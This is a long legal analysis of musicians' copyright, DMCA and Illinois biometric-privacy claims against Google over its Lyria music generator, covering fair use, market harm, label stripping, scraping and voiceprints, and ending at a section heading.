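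In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, Sag (2025) criticized the trial court for barely explaining why Ross's behind-the-scenes copying differed from the copying in *Authors Guild*. Google could raise the same objection. But the book search in *Authors Guild* helped people find books, some of which they then bought, while Lyria doesn't help anyone find Kogon's album. The Copyright Office describes such training as modestly transformative, which seems about right.

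Arguing that its use is transformative may help Google less in Chicago than it would in California. In *Kienitz v. Sconnie Nation* (2014), a case about a photograph on a T-shirt, the Seventh Circuit worried that emphasizing transformation could override the copyright owner's right to control adaptations. It preferred to apply the four statutory factors and called market effect usually the most important. Anthropic and Meta won largely because judges found their uses so transformative, so Google can't assume that Harjani will rule the same way.

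How Google got the music could also affect the first factor. Alsup was more lenient about books Anthropic had bought than about books it had pirated. Google's case falls somewhere in between. It already had the files that artists uploaded to YouTube, and it was allowed to keep them for hosting even if the YouTube license didn't cover training. Its position is weaker for albums that fans uploaded without permission and for any music it took from other platforms.

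The musicians would also like to use Billboard's report that Google trained on major-label music first and approached the labels afterwards, but it may not help them. According to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the judges in the Ross appeal asked whether bad faith belongs in the fair use analysis at all, and Ross replied that a company doesn't lose fair use because someone refused it permission.

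### Creative works, copied whole

The second factor favors the musicians because copyright protects creative work more strongly than factual work, and songs are highly creative. Before the Ross appeal, Jahner (2026) pointed out in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that Westlaw's headnotes were relatively uncreative, and Ross still lost. But judges rarely decide a case on this factor.

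On the third factor, the musicians allege that Google copied their songs in full. Copying a whole work usually weighs against fair use, but Google won an earlier case over copying whole books for its search engine, because the search engine needed all the text. For similar reasons, Alsup and Chhabria both accepted that training on whole books was reasonable. Google can argue that a model must be trained on complete songs to learn how a verse leads into a chorus.

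The musicians have a better argument about storage. Loevy & Loevy allege that Google kept a permanent archive for any future product, which is harder to justify than the copies that training requires. Alsup judged the pirated library separately from the training that drew on it, and Harjani could do the same with Google's archive, although Google's files weren't necessarily pirated.

### Songs that copy songs

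Rights holders usually describe three kinds of market harm. In a brief filed in the Ross appeal, the AI Coalition for Data Integrity and other groups distinguished between direct substitution, lost licensing fees and market dilution.

A generated song that copies one of Kogon's would be the clearest case of substitution. No judge doubts that this counts as harm, but the musicians haven't publicly identified a Lyria output that repeats one of their songs. In *Kadrey*, even the plaintiffs couldn't get Meta's Llama to reproduce more than about 50 words of any of their books, and this kind of harm was no longer at issue in the case.

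Google's output filter would help it argue that its copying for training does little damage, though the filter wouldn't excuse the earlier copying. Anthropic agreed in January 2025 to maintain guardrails against reproducing the publishers' lyrics, which suggests that a company can reduce such reproduction without retraining its model.

### A flood of competing music

The market dilution argument is stronger for music than for most other kinds of work. A podcast producer who needs 20 seconds of cheerful music will accept almost any cheerful track, whereas a reader who wants a particular memoir usually won't accept a generated one. Chhabria also expected dilution to hurt little-known authors more than famous ones, and nearly all of the plaintiffs are little known.

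The musicians don't have to show that the use of any one song harmed the market. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), the Supreme Court told judges to consider what would happen to the market if everyone did what the defendant did. Kogon's album is a tiny part of any training set, but independent music as a whole is a significant part.

Google has two good replies. The first is that the competition is lawful. Under the Copyright Act, the copyright in a sound recording doesn't cover imitations, so anyone may hire a band to sound exactly like Directrix as long as they don't copy its compositions. Google can argue that if musicians must accept competition from human soundalikes, a court shouldn't count competition from artificial ones against it. The musicians would answer that Google, unlike a soundalike band, copied millions of recordings to train its model.

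The other reply, which seems stronger, is that the harm comes from AI music in general and not from the copying. If Google had trained Lyria only on licensed music, it would still have released a cheap generator, and the podcast producer might still have stopped buying music. Loevy & Loevy make this reply easier by presenting Magenta RealTime as the legal alternative, since many buyers of background music want instrumentals like the ones it makes.

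So the musicians need to show that the unlicensed recordings made Lyria a better substitute. That is plausible for songs with polished vocals but much less so for background instrumentals.

Seventh Circuit precedent doesn't clearly favor either side. In *Ty v. Publications International* (2002), a dispute over books about Beanie Babies, Judge Richard Posner distinguished copying that complements a work, as nails complement hammers, from copying that replaces it, as screws can replace nails. Lyria's songs look more like replacements. But Posner was writing about products that contained copies of the originals, and most of Lyria's songs presumably don't.

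### Lost fees for training licenses

If Google had asked permission, it might have had to pay. Treating that lost fee as market harm is partly circular, because a company owes a fee only if its use isn't fair. Judges Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count it. Judge Lee, who denied the publishers an injunction against Anthropic in March 2025, also objected that they were asking her to define a licensing market before anyone had settled fair use.

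Other authorities have been more willing to recognize a market for AI training data. According to Sag, the trial judge in Ross found that the startup had harmed a market for legal AI training data. After the appeal argument, Sterne Kessler concluded that some courts may recognize such a market while it is still emerging. The Copyright Office would count lost licensing fees as market harm where licensing is already happening or is likely to be feasible.

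Music is a good test of whether a licensing market weighs against fair use, because the major labels have already signed licensing deals with AI music companies. The Seventh Circuit considered existing licenses in *BMG v. Gonzalez* (2005), where it rejected a woman's defense that she had downloaded songs only to sample them and noted that online stores paid for the right to offer samples.

However, a market for Universal's catalog doesn't prove there is one for the Burjeks' home recordings. The musicians would need to show that companies also license independent music for training, perhaps through distributors. Even then, each musician's share could be very small, since a model may learn from millions of songs.

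### How much AI music is there, and does anyone listen?

The best public count of AI music comes from Deezer, a French streaming service that scans new uploads with its own detection software. In January 2025, it found about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or 10% of uploads. That rose to 50,000 a day (34%) by November and about 60,000 (39%) in January 2026.

Very few people were playing AI tracks. In November 2025 they made up about 0.5% of streams on Deezer, which judged up to 70% of those plays to be fraudulent, typically generated by bots to collect royalties. If so, real listeners could have accounted for as little as 0.15% of all streams. Streaming services generally divide a pool of money according to plays, so at that level AI songs would barely have reduced anyone's royalties.

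Deezer paid for this research and sells its detection technology, so it benefits when people worry about AI uploads. Its software recognizes the output of popular generators such as Suno and Udio, but the published totals don't show how much came from Lyria. The totals also miss the market that most worries the plaintiffs, because a Lyria clip used in an advertisement may never reach a streaming service.

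Spotify's figures are less useful. The company said in September 2025 that it had removed more than 75 million "spammy" tracks in a year, but did not say how many were AI-generated.

Most AI-generated songs apparently never reach a streaming service. Suno told investors that its users were making about seven million tracks a day, according to a pitch deck that Billboard described in November 2025. Deezer was receiving 50,000 AI tracks a day from all sources at the time, less than 1% of that. The comparison is rough, and Suno had a reason to make its usage look high.

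Listeners may have trouble recognizing AI music. Deezer paid the polling company Ipsos to survey 9,000 people in eight countries, who heard two AI songs and one human song, and 97% failed to tell which were which. If they had guessed at random for each song, about one in eight would have got all three right, so the respondents did worse than chance. The choice of songs probably misled them, and a different three might have produced a very different figure.

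Flavio Figueiredo and colleagues ran a more careful experiment in 2025 with songs that Suno's users had made. People asked to pick the AI song out of a pair did so more reliably when the two songs were similar. Neither test measured whether anyone would have paid for the human song. A music buyer might also know that a track is artificial and choose it because it is cheap.

### What the collecting societies predict

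Collecting societies, which gather royalties for songwriters and publishers, have paid for the best-known forecasts of lost income.

| Who paid | Who did the work | Method | Income at risk in 2028 | Total loss by 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMA and SACEM (Germany and France), January 2024 | Goldmedia | Survey of about 15,000 members and a market model | 27% | €2.7 billion |
| APRA AMCOS (Australia and New Zealand), August 2024 | Goldmedia | Survey of more than 4,200 members and a market model | 23% | A$519 million |
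| CISAC (collecting societies worldwide), December 2024 | PMP Strategy | Market model and interviews | 24% | €10 billion |

The percentages are very close, but they aren't three independent measurements. Goldmedia produced two of them, and all three sponsors want AI companies to pay their members. More importantly, these are predictions about a market that had barely started, published more than a year before Google launched Lyria 3. Even if members' fears are sincere, they give a court little evidence of lost sales.

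CISAC's consultants also predicted that AI music would take about 20% of streaming revenue in 2028 and about 60% of revenue at music libraries, which license ready-made tracks for film, television and advertising. The streaming forecast looks doubtful because AI music's share of plays on Deezer, 0.5% in late 2025, would have to grow about fortyfold in three years. The library forecast is more believable because buyers there want music that fits a scene and often don't care who made it.

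No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured what composers earned from sync or production music before and after generators became popular. The IFPI, the record labels' international trade body, reported that labels' sync revenue rose 6.4% in 2024, to $650 million. That suggests labels' sync revenue didn't collapse early on, but the figure leaves out songwriters' fees and much of the production-music business, and it predates Lyria 3.

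### Will Lyria take sync work, or help people who would never have bought any?

Loevy & Loevy's most specific theory of harm is that Lyria 3 and ProducerAI will take sync work in podcasts, games and advertisements. Sync licensing pays a negotiated fee for each use instead of a fraction of a cent per stream, so one lost placement could cost a musician more than thousands of lost streams.

The complaint doesn't describe any lost placement, but the musicians sued only 16 days after Google released Lyria 3, so they could hardly have described one that it caused. They have since had most of a year to look for evidence.

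Magnus Fiennes, who composes for television and advertising, is the plaintiff most likely to have evidence of lost income. His invoices could show whether his sync fees and commissions fell after February 2026, and former clients could testify about what they used instead. An economist could then compare sales of background instrumentals, which are easy to replace, with sales of songs that buyers choose for the performer. If only the instrumentals lost sales, AI would be a likely cause. Even that wouldn't show whether the losses came from Lyria or Suno, or whether Google's copying caused them.

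The economists Samuel Goldberg and H. Tai Lam studied an online image marketplace that began to accept AI-generated work. The total number of images for sale rose sharply, while the number made by humans fell. Each side in the Lyria case could cite the study, because buyers had more choice but human artists faced more competition.

Google would emphasize that Lyria lets people make music even if they can't play an instrument or afford a studio. It announced Lyria 3 in a blog post titled "A new way to express yourself". The argument has some legal support, because in *Google v. Oracle* (2021) the Supreme Court said that judges should consider the public benefits of copying as well as the owner's losses. Someone who generates a birthday song for a friend would not otherwise have hired Fiennes. Suno generates seven million tracks a day and far fewer reach Deezer, which suggests that much of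 the use is personal use of this kind.

But a company that licensed its training music could offer the same birthday songs, perhaps at a slightly higher price. The benefit to the public therefore supports Google's case mainly if licensing enough music would have been impractical. Loevy & Loevy say that Google had the money, technology and industry contacts to license the music. Google probably could have reached deals with the major labels, but it is less certain that it could have done so with millions of independent musicians.

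Google also has the best evidence on this point, because users' prompts to Lyria should show how many asked for a birthday song and how many asked for 30 seconds of upbeat music for an advertisement.

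## Did Google strip ownership labels, bypass access controls or answer for users' copying?

The claim that Google stripped ownership labels from the musicians' songs is the best of these five counts, though it isn't very strong. The musicians have almost no evidence that Google bypassed access controls on other companies' streaming services. To support their claims about users' copying, they need a Lyria song that copies one of theirs, and nobody has presented one.

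The three DMCA counts matter most to Mell and the four members of Directrix. Courts have generally let people sue under the DMCA without registering their works first, so these counts could keep the five in the case even if Judge Harjani dismisses their copyright claims.

### What happened to the names and titles

Under section 1202(b) of the DMCA, the musicians must show that their works carried copyright management information (CMI), that Google intentionally removed or altered it without permission, and that Google knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that this would help or hide infringement. A company can also violate this section by distributing copies that it knows have lost their CMI.

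Loevy & Loevy allege that Google's software kept the sound of each recording and discarded the artist's name, the title, the copyright notice and the ISRC, a code that links a recording to the people who should be paid for it. They also allege that Google sent unlabeled copies to outside contractors. Elsewhere in the complaint, they cite Lyria 3's model card as evidence that Google shared copies. The card mentions evaluators outside the development group and "human red teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. But those evaluators could be Google employees, and testers don't need the training recordings to test the finished model.

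Google's lawyers object that the musicians haven't identified which copyright management information was attached to which song, or when Google removed it. Kogon can easily supply the first detail by looking up his own recording codes, but only Google knows the date of any removal.

It is less clear that Google discarded the labels. The text Google used to train MuLan included song titles and artists' names. If Google files its training audio under YouTube video IDs, it can also trace each clip to an upload. Loevy & Loevy could answer that the audio no longer carries the label, so nobody outside Google can tell whose it is. That argument might succeed, but it is a milder accusation than the one in the complaint.

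### Does the copy have to be identical?

Google's lawyers also argue that section 1202 applies only to identical copies, though the word "identical" doesn't appear in it. Judges developed the rule for people who make something new from someone else's work, because a painter who imitates a photograph and leaves off the photographer's name hasn't removed it from anything.

Judges disagree about whether the copy must be identical, even within the federal court for Northern California. In *Doe v. GitHub* (2024), programmers complained that an AI coding assistant reproduced their code without its license notices, and a judge there dismissed the claim because the output wasn't identical. Another judge applied the same rule to AI image generators in *Andersen v. Stability AI*. Later that year, a third judge held in *Beijing Meishe v. TikTok*, a dispute over video-editing software, that the section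 contains no such requirement.

Google's argument that tokenized clips of a recording aren't identical to the recording seems weak. Tokens and latents are compressed music that a decoder can play, and an MP3 isn't identical to the studio master either. If compressing a file were enough to avoid section 1202, the section would protect hardly any music online.

The rule makes more sense for Lyria's outputs, since a new song in Kogon's style never carried Kogon's name. Google's main Chicago precedent, *Design Basics v. WK Olson Architects* (2019), was about house designs that somebody had drawn separately, which resemble an output much more than a training copy.

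### Did a missing label hurt anyone?

The Seventh Circuit is fairly strict about standing. In *Meyers v. Nicolet Restaurant* (2016), a restaurant printed a customer's full card expiration date on his receipt, which federal law forbids. The court held that he had no standing because nobody else saw the receipt. *Dinerstein v. Google* (2023) is closer to this case. A hospital gave Google anonymized patient records to help develop predictive software, and the court found that a patient who sued had no concrete injury.

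Google's lawyers cite both decisions and argue that an unlabeled copy inside Google's systems does not harm a musician. Judges in AI cases have disagreed about this too.

| Case | Who sued, and over what | What happened to the claim about removed CMI |
|---|---|---|
| *Doe v. GitHub*, 2024 | Programmers, over a coding assistant | Judge dismissed it because the output wasn't identical |
| *Andersen v. Stability AI*, 2024 | Artists, over image generators | Judge dismissed it for the same reason |
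| *Raw Story v. OpenAI*, November 2024 | News sites, over ChatGPT | Judge dismissed it because the sites had no concrete injury |
| *The Intercept v. OpenAI*, February 2025 | A news site, over ChatGPT | Judge let it go ahead |
| *Kadrey v. Meta*, March and June 2025 | Authors, over language models | Judge let it go ahead, then ruled for Meta |
| *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI*, December 2025 | A publisher, over ChatGPT | Judge let it go ahead |

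*Raw Story* is the best of these cases for Google. Judge Colleen McMahon thought the news sites were really objecting to unpaid training, not missing labels, and the same is probably true of the musicians. But in *The Intercept*, Judge Jed Rakoff of the same New York court compared removing CMI to copyright infringement, which counts as an injury even if the copier never shows anyone the copy.

A third judge in that court, Stein (2025), also let a case continue, refusing in *Opinion & Order* to dismiss Ziff Davis's claims about removed CMI. More recently, a California judge dismissed an artist's claim that Meta had removed CMI from art used in training, but let the artist revise it, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*.

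The same could easily happen in Chicago. A dismissal for lack of standing is normally without prejudice, so Google probably can't use this argument to end the DMCA claims for good. The musicians would then have to connect the missing labels to some loss, perhaps by showing that Google or a contractor would have looked for the owner if the name had still been there, which would be hard to prove.

### What Google knew

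Intent is probably the musicians' biggest long-term problem. Loevy & Loevy argue that a company that runs Content ID understands why ownership labels matter, and that removing them makes copied songs harder to trace. Google's lawyers reply that its software treated every file alike and didn't target anyone's ownership labels. They also cite Google's output filters as evidence that it wasn't trying to help infringers.

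Removing ownership labels can be intentional even if the software treats every file alike, because someone designed the software. But converting sound into tokens drops any attached text for ordinary technical reasons, and a judge may want evidence of another motive. In *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018), software for real estate listings stripped metadata from photographs. The photographers lost because they couldn't show that the company knew this would lead to infringement.

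In *Kadrey*, the authors had stronger facts than the musicians do. They alleged that Meta had deliberately deleted copyright notices from books, and Judge Chhabria thought Meta might have done so to stop its model from repeating the notices and revealing what it had trained on. He still rejected the claim in June 2025 because he had just decided that the training was fair use, so Meta had no infringement to hide. If Google wins on fair use or the YouTube license, the musicians' CMI claim will probably fail for the same reason.

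### Crediting the user

Count VII is about labels that Google adds. Section 1202(a) forbids knowingly providing false copyright management information with the intent to help or hide infringement. That knowledge and intent are harder to prove than having reason to know. Loevy & Loevy's example is ProducerAI, which credits tracks and playlists to the user's account name.

For Kogon's claim, that credit is false only if the song contains some of Kogon's work. The musicians allege that some songs do, but they have no example. Google's lawyers also argue that people who put their own name on their own version of a work haven't falsified anything.

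Even plaintiffs who can identify their own material may lose on intent. Law360's *Al Jazeera Beats DMCA Claim, For Now, In Storm Video Suit* reports that a California judge dismissed videographers' claim that Al Jazeera falsified the credit on weather footage, because they hadn't plausibly alleged that the network meant to facilitate infringement. Harjani will probably dismiss Count VII.

### Access controls on Spotify and other services

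Section 1201 of the DMCA forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. It also forbids supplying tools for circumventing access controls or copy controls. But it doesn't forbid the act of circumventing a copy control, so circumvention cases often depend on whether a measure limits access or only copying.

Loevy & Loevy accuse Google of taking recordings from Apple Music, Spotify, Tidal, Amazon Music and Deezer, either directly or through data vendors. They name other companies' services because accusing Google of breaking into its own site wouldn't make sense. They make the accusation on information and belief and don't identify a vendor, a date or a song.

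Google's lawyers reply that the company had no need to circumvent anything because the musicians put their songs on YouTube. This doesn't answer an accusation about Spotify, but it is a good practical point. The musicians' main theory is that Google already had their music, and if so, it had less reason to take the same songs from a competitor. The count makes the most sense for Mell, whose songs may never have been on YouTube.

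The vendor theory also has a legal gap. Section 1201 covers people who circumvent access controls and people who supply the tools, but it doesn't mention people who buy the resulting recordings, so the musicians would probably have to show that a vendor was acting for Google.

Google's lawyers also argue that Spotify's protections don't control access to a song that anyone can play on YouTube, just as a lock on the back door doesn't control access to a house if the front door is open. They take the comparison from *CouponCabin v. Savings.com* (2016), in which an Indiana judge dismissed a claim about a website that was open to anyone it hadn't specifically blocked. The argument can't be right in every case, because courts have long protected the encryption on DVDs, even for films that television channels also broadcast.

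### The YouTube creators' suits

Other companies have tried the open-door argument in several suits over YouTube videos. Ted Entertainment, which runs YouTube channels, and other creators sued Amazon, OpenAI and Apple on April 3, 2026. According to Law360's *YouTube Creators Say Amazon, OpenAI, Apple Scrape For AI* (2026), the creators accuse the companies of circumventing YouTube's protections to copy millions of videos for video generators. Section 1201 claims probably appeal to creators who never registered their videos, and may let them avoid some of the argument over fair use.

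MacRumors' *Apple Responds to Lawsuit Filed by Three YouTube Channels* (2026) quotes Apple's lawyers' argument that YouTube may try to prevent downloading but doesn't control access to videos that anyone can watch. The lawyers described the creators' videos as having "No password. No payment. No lock. No key." Law360's *Apple Says YouTube AI Scraping Suit Fails Under DMCA* reports that Apple also accused the creators of suing under the wrong part of the law. The creators distinguish between watching a video on YouTube and getting the underlying file, which they say YouTube restricts.

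Judges have mostly let these cases continue:

- **Udio, April 15.** Judge Alvin Hellerstein in New York let Sony pursue a claim that the music startup got around YouTube's measures against "stream ripping", or saving streamed material as files. Udio had argued that the measures control copying, not access, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid* (2026).
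- **Snap, August.** The company must face creators' claims about its video models, as MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026) reports.
- **ByteDance, October 2.** MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026) names the judge as Jacqueline Scott Corley and one of the models as MagicVideo. She found it plausible that ByteDance had circumvented at least some of YouTube's protections, according to Law360.
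- **Apple, October 9.** Judge Richard Seeborg let the creators go ahead, as MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026) reports.
- **Runway AI, fall.** A New York judge refused to dismiss a similar suit, according to Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*.

OpenAI's request for dismissal still seems to be pending. Ted Entertainment's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), which the creators' lawyers filed on August 24, describes YouTube as a "controlled streaming environment".

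At a July hearing in the creators' suit against Nvidia, a judge asked whether the case was really a copyright dispute (Miller, 2026, *US judge questions if Nvidia AI training lawsuit is copyright dispute*). Circumvention claims also depend on the type of barrier. Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI* (2025) explains that Judge Stein dismissed such a claim based on robots.txt, a file that asks automated programs to stay away but doesn't stop them.

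These rulings support the musicians' legal arguments but add almost no support for their factual claims. ByteDance and Apple don't own YouTube, so if they had millions of its videos, they or a supplier presumably bypassed whatever protections it has. Google, which owns YouTube, could have the same videos without bypassing anything.

Google's lawyers also have to be careful not to push the open-door argument too far. Google uses a system called SearchGuard to keep bots out of its search results, which any person can open for free. In a suit by Reddit, a judge classed SearchGuard as an access control under section 1201, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). Google itself sued SerpApi, a company that sells scraped search results, over the same system in December 2025.

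### A user has to copy something first

Counts VIII and IX seek to hold Google responsible for its users' infringement, so the musicians must first show that a user infringed. They allege on information and belief that users generate songs that copy the musicians' work and post them on YouTube and elsewhere. They also allege that users upload copyrighted recordings and use Google's tools to extend or edit them. They don't identify a song in either category.

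Courts have less reason to excuse vague allegations here than in claims about Google's training files, because anyone can use Lyria 3 and the musicians know their own songs.

Plaintiffs who cited specific outputs have done much better. When Stein let authors sue over ChatGPT's outputs in October 2025, he relied on two outputs about George R.R. Martin's novels, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can't Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025). Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. alleged that the video generator Hailuo AI produced "near perfect likenesses" of their characters, as quoted in Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026). The judge included an alleged copy of R2-D2 and C-3PO in his opinion, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Blumenfeld Jr. rejects motions to dismiss of Shanghai Xiyu Jizki Tech* (2026), and also let the claims about users'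 infringement continue.

If Kogon got Lyria to repeat one of his choruses, that would be good evidence of what it can do, but he might still need to find another user who had done the same. In March 2025, Judge Lee dismissed the music publishers' claims about Claude's users because the publishers hadn't identified infringement by anyone else. She let a revised version of the claims go ahead that October.

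A copied song could also show that Google itself infringed, since its servers make the music. Loevy & Loevy make a version of this argument in Count IV, alleging that outputs that reuse the plaintiffs' compositions are unauthorized derivative works.

### Why a soundalike isn't enough

Section 114(b) of the Copyright Act lets anyone hire a soundalike band. The copyright in a recording doesn't cover an "independent fixation of other sounds", meaning a new recording, even if it imitates the old one perfectly.

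The Seventh Circuit applied this rule in *Richardson v. Kharbouch* (2025). A producer claimed that the rapper French Montana had copied his beat, but the producer had registered only the sound recording, not the composition. He therefore had to prove that the rapper had duplicated the recording itself, and he lost.

Lyria makes this more complicated because its songs aren't independent in the way that a cover band's are. If the model memorized Kogon's recording and rebuilt it almost exactly, a judge could reasonably call the result a duplicate. If it only sang in a similar voice over similar guitars, section 114(b) would protect Google and the user. (Whether a voice belongs to the singer under other laws is a separate dispute.)

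The rule applies only to sound recordings, so a generated song that repeats Kogon's melody or lyrics could still infringe the composition. It also doesn't excuse copying the original recording to train the model, so it doesn't affect Counts I and II.

### What *Cox v. Sony* changed

Loevy & Loevy wrote the contributory infringement claim for a test that the Supreme Court rejected 19 days later. Under that test, a company was liable if it knew about someone's infringement and materially contributed to it. The lawyers therefore emphasize that Google supplied the models, servers and sharing buttons, and that it admitted its filters weren't foolproof.

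Cox, an internet provider, received more than 160,000 notices in 2013 and 2014 that its subscribers were sharing music illegally. It permanently disconnected only 32 subscribers for infringement, while cutting off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded Sony and other record companies $1 billion in 2019. In 2024 an appeals court threw out the damages and the finding of vicarious liability, but upheld contributory liability because Cox had kept serving people it knew were infringing.

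The Supreme Court reversed that finding on March 25, 2026. It held that a company that provides a service is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use the service for infringement. Plaintiffs can prove that intent in two ways, by showing that the company induced the infringement or tailored the service to it. Law360's *The Biggest Copyright Rulings Of 2026* (2026) describes the decision as limiting the liability of internet providers, but the wording Google quotes covers providers of any service.

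Judges have already applied the new test to AI companies. In *Nazemian v. Nvidia*, authors alleged that Nvidia gave customers scripts whose only purpose was to speed up infringement. The judge let the contributory infringement claim continue, partly because the scripts could count as a service tailored to infringement, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026).

Lyria is hard to describe that way because it can write a birthday song without copying anyone. The musicians' best candidate is the tool that extends or edits uploaded recordings, but users can also apply it to their own demos. Advertising that encouraged people to upload hit songs would be evidence of inducement, but the complaint doesn't mention any. Count VIII will probably fail as written.

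### Control and profit

The vicarious claim has a slightly better chance because it doesn't require intent. The musicians must show that Google had the right and ability to supervise a user's infringement and a direct financial interest in it.

To show that Google controls its users, Loevy & Loevy point out that it can log their prompts, filter outputs and suspend them. Google's lawyers answer that controlling its own systems isn't the same as controlling its users. They cite *Perfect 10 v. Visa* (2007), in which an appeals court held that Visa wasn't responsible for websites that sold stolen photographs. That comparison is weak because Visa only processed payments for the websites, while Google generates the songs on its own servers and can refuse requests.

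*Nazemian* gives Google some support, because the judge dismissed the vicarious claim on the ground that Nvidia controlled only its own tools. But the judge contrasted Nvidia with a company that keeps central control and can block users, which describes Google's role with Lyria 3 fairly well. Google's role with Magenta RealTime, which people run on their own computers, is closer to Nvidia's.

The musicians' argument that Google profits from users' infringement is weaker. They say Google earns money from subscriptions and that its products become more appealing as the songs get closer to licensed music. But a good substitute for licensed music isn't necessarily a copy of it, and people who subscribe to make original songs aren't paying for infringement. Google's records might show whether some customers subscribe to copy existing music, but the musicians are unlikely to get those records for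 this claim until they can identify at least one user who did.

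## Did Google take the musicians' voices or identities?

Google may well have trained Lyria on recordings of some of the musicians singing, but the musicians haven't shown that it measured anyone's voice in a way that could identify the singer. They also haven't pointed to a Lyria song that sounds like one of them. These gaps weaken most of the claims about voices and identities, but the musicians have a fairly good answer to Google's argument that copyright law displaces the claims altogether.

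### Why the musicians sued in Illinois

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) requires a company, before it collects someone's voiceprint, to tell them in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and to get a written release. Baird Holm's *Evolving AI Claims* traces the 2008 act to a worry that people can't replace a stolen biometric trait. People can sue for fixed sums without proving that they lost money.

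BIPA appeals to musicians because fair use is a defense only to copyright infringement. According to ABA Journal's *Musicians in this state are suing AI companies under biometric privacy law*, Matthew Kugler, a law professor at Northwestern University, called the biometric claims novel and said they could let plaintiffs avoid that defense. If Google took David Woulard's voiceprint, it could owe him money even if a judge ruled that the training was fair use.

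Woulard, the two Burjeks and the four members of Directrix bring this claim because they live in Illinois. Loevy & Loevy describe all seven as having distinctive voices, but the BIPA count doesn't identify who sings on which song.

In May 2026, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act Litigation v. AI companies* (2026) listed a dozen such suits, ten of them in the Chicago federal court. Judge Harjani is also hearing another of these, *Adams v. Google*. Loevy & Loevy also sued Google in May on behalf of a group of broadcasters and audiobook narrators. By early August, Google had asked the court to dismiss that suit too, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026), so another judge could be the first to decide whether training on a voice means taking a voiceprint.

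Google may have another defense that it hasn't raised yet, because Illinois statutes generally cover only events that happened mainly in Illinois. Loevy & Loevy argue that the musicians suffered the harm there, but Google hasn't said where it trained Lyria and may have done so in another state.

### What counts as a voiceprint?

BIPA covers voiceprints but doesn't define them. Loevy & Loevy's *Google BIPA Complaint* (2026), from the narrators' suit, describes a voiceprint as a mathematical capture of features such as pitch, timbre and resonance. Google's lawyers prefer the definition in Black's Law Dictionary, which requires a measurement made "for the purpose of identifying an individual speaker". They also cite a 2017 opinion by the Illinois attorney general's office that treats a voiceprint as something that identifies a person.

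The musicians' main argument is inferred from what Lyria 3 can do. It sings realistically in whatever kind of voice the user picks. Loevy & Loevy argue that Google couldn't have built a model that does this without extracting and storing the traits that distinguish one voice from another.

The argument is partly right, because a model has to learn what voices sound like before it can generate singing. But it can learn what "gravelly" means from thousands of recordings captioned with that word, without keeping a separate measurement of any singer's voice.

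### Speaker embeddings and music models

Engineers build a speaker-recognition system by training a network on recordings labeled by speaker. The network turns each recording into a list of a few hundred numbers, called a speaker embedding. Training moves the lists for the same person closer together, whatever the person is saying, and moves the lists for different people apart. To compare two recordings with embeddings *a* and *b*, the system calculates

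similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|),

where |*a*| is the length of *a* as a vector. The result is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction. Above a threshold that the engineers choose, the system reports a match.

Since October 2017, Amazon's Alexa has offered Voice ID, a feature that recognizes individual users by their voices. *The Class Action Weekly Wire Episode 128* (Duane Morris, 2025) discusses a BIPA suit over Voice ID in which a Chicago judge certified a class of 1.2 million people. Unlike a music generator, which doesn't need to know who is singing, Voice ID has to store something about each user's voice to recognize them.

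| Data | What it represents | Could it identify a singer? |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker embedding | One person's voice | Yes, that is its purpose |
| Tokens or latents | One recording, with voice and instruments together | Only with further analysis |
| MuLan's style summary | The overall sound of a clip | Perhaps partly |
| The model's parameters | Patterns from all the training music | Not directly |

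MuLan's summaries are the data in a music model that come closest to speaker embeddings. MuLan's training text included artists' names, so two songs by Woulard might get similar summaries, but the similarity could come from the guitars or the production rather than the voice. An expert could test this by putting Woulard's vocals over several backing tracks, doing the same with other singers, and checking whether MuLan groups the clips by singer. Even a positive result would matter only if Google used MuLan for Lyria 3, which it hasn't confirmed.

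An expert could also train a small program to recognize singers from Lyria's latents, probably fairly well, but a similar program would work on an MP3 too. If data counted as a voiceprint whenever further analysis could identify the singer, every streaming service would be holding millions of voiceprints, and it is hard to believe that Illinois lawmakers meant that.

Google's lawyers also say the musicians haven't identified any step at which Google isolated their voices. The musicians could answer that the developers of Lyria RealTime separated the vocals in its training music from the instruments. This separation doesn't identify the singers, but it is more specific than anything in the complaint's voiceprint argument.

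### The privacy notice and the open model

Loevy & Loevy's best document is the privacy notice for ProducerAI, which warns users that the models "may extract a biometric voiceprint from your vocal recording". The notice also allows Google to share voiceprints with outside companies that process data, and to use them to improve its AI. The firm argues that Google does the same kind of processing when it trains its models.

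Google's lawyers reply that the notice covers recordings that users upload, and they are clearly right about the passage they quote. The two cases also differ technically, because a tool that continues a user's own vocal has to capture that person's voice, while a model in training only has to get better at producing voices in general. The notice shows that Google's music products may handle voiceprints, but not that Google took one from a Directrix song.

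Google's argument about Magenta RealTime is weaker. Its lawyers point out that anyone can inspect the model's parameters and that the musicians haven't found a voiceprint there. But the model was trained mostly on instrumental music, so it is an unlikely place to find the Burjeks' voices. A voiceprint also wouldn't appear in a model's parameters as a labeled entry. If Google made voiceprints, they would more likely be in the files it used to prepare the training data.

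### How judges have treated similar data

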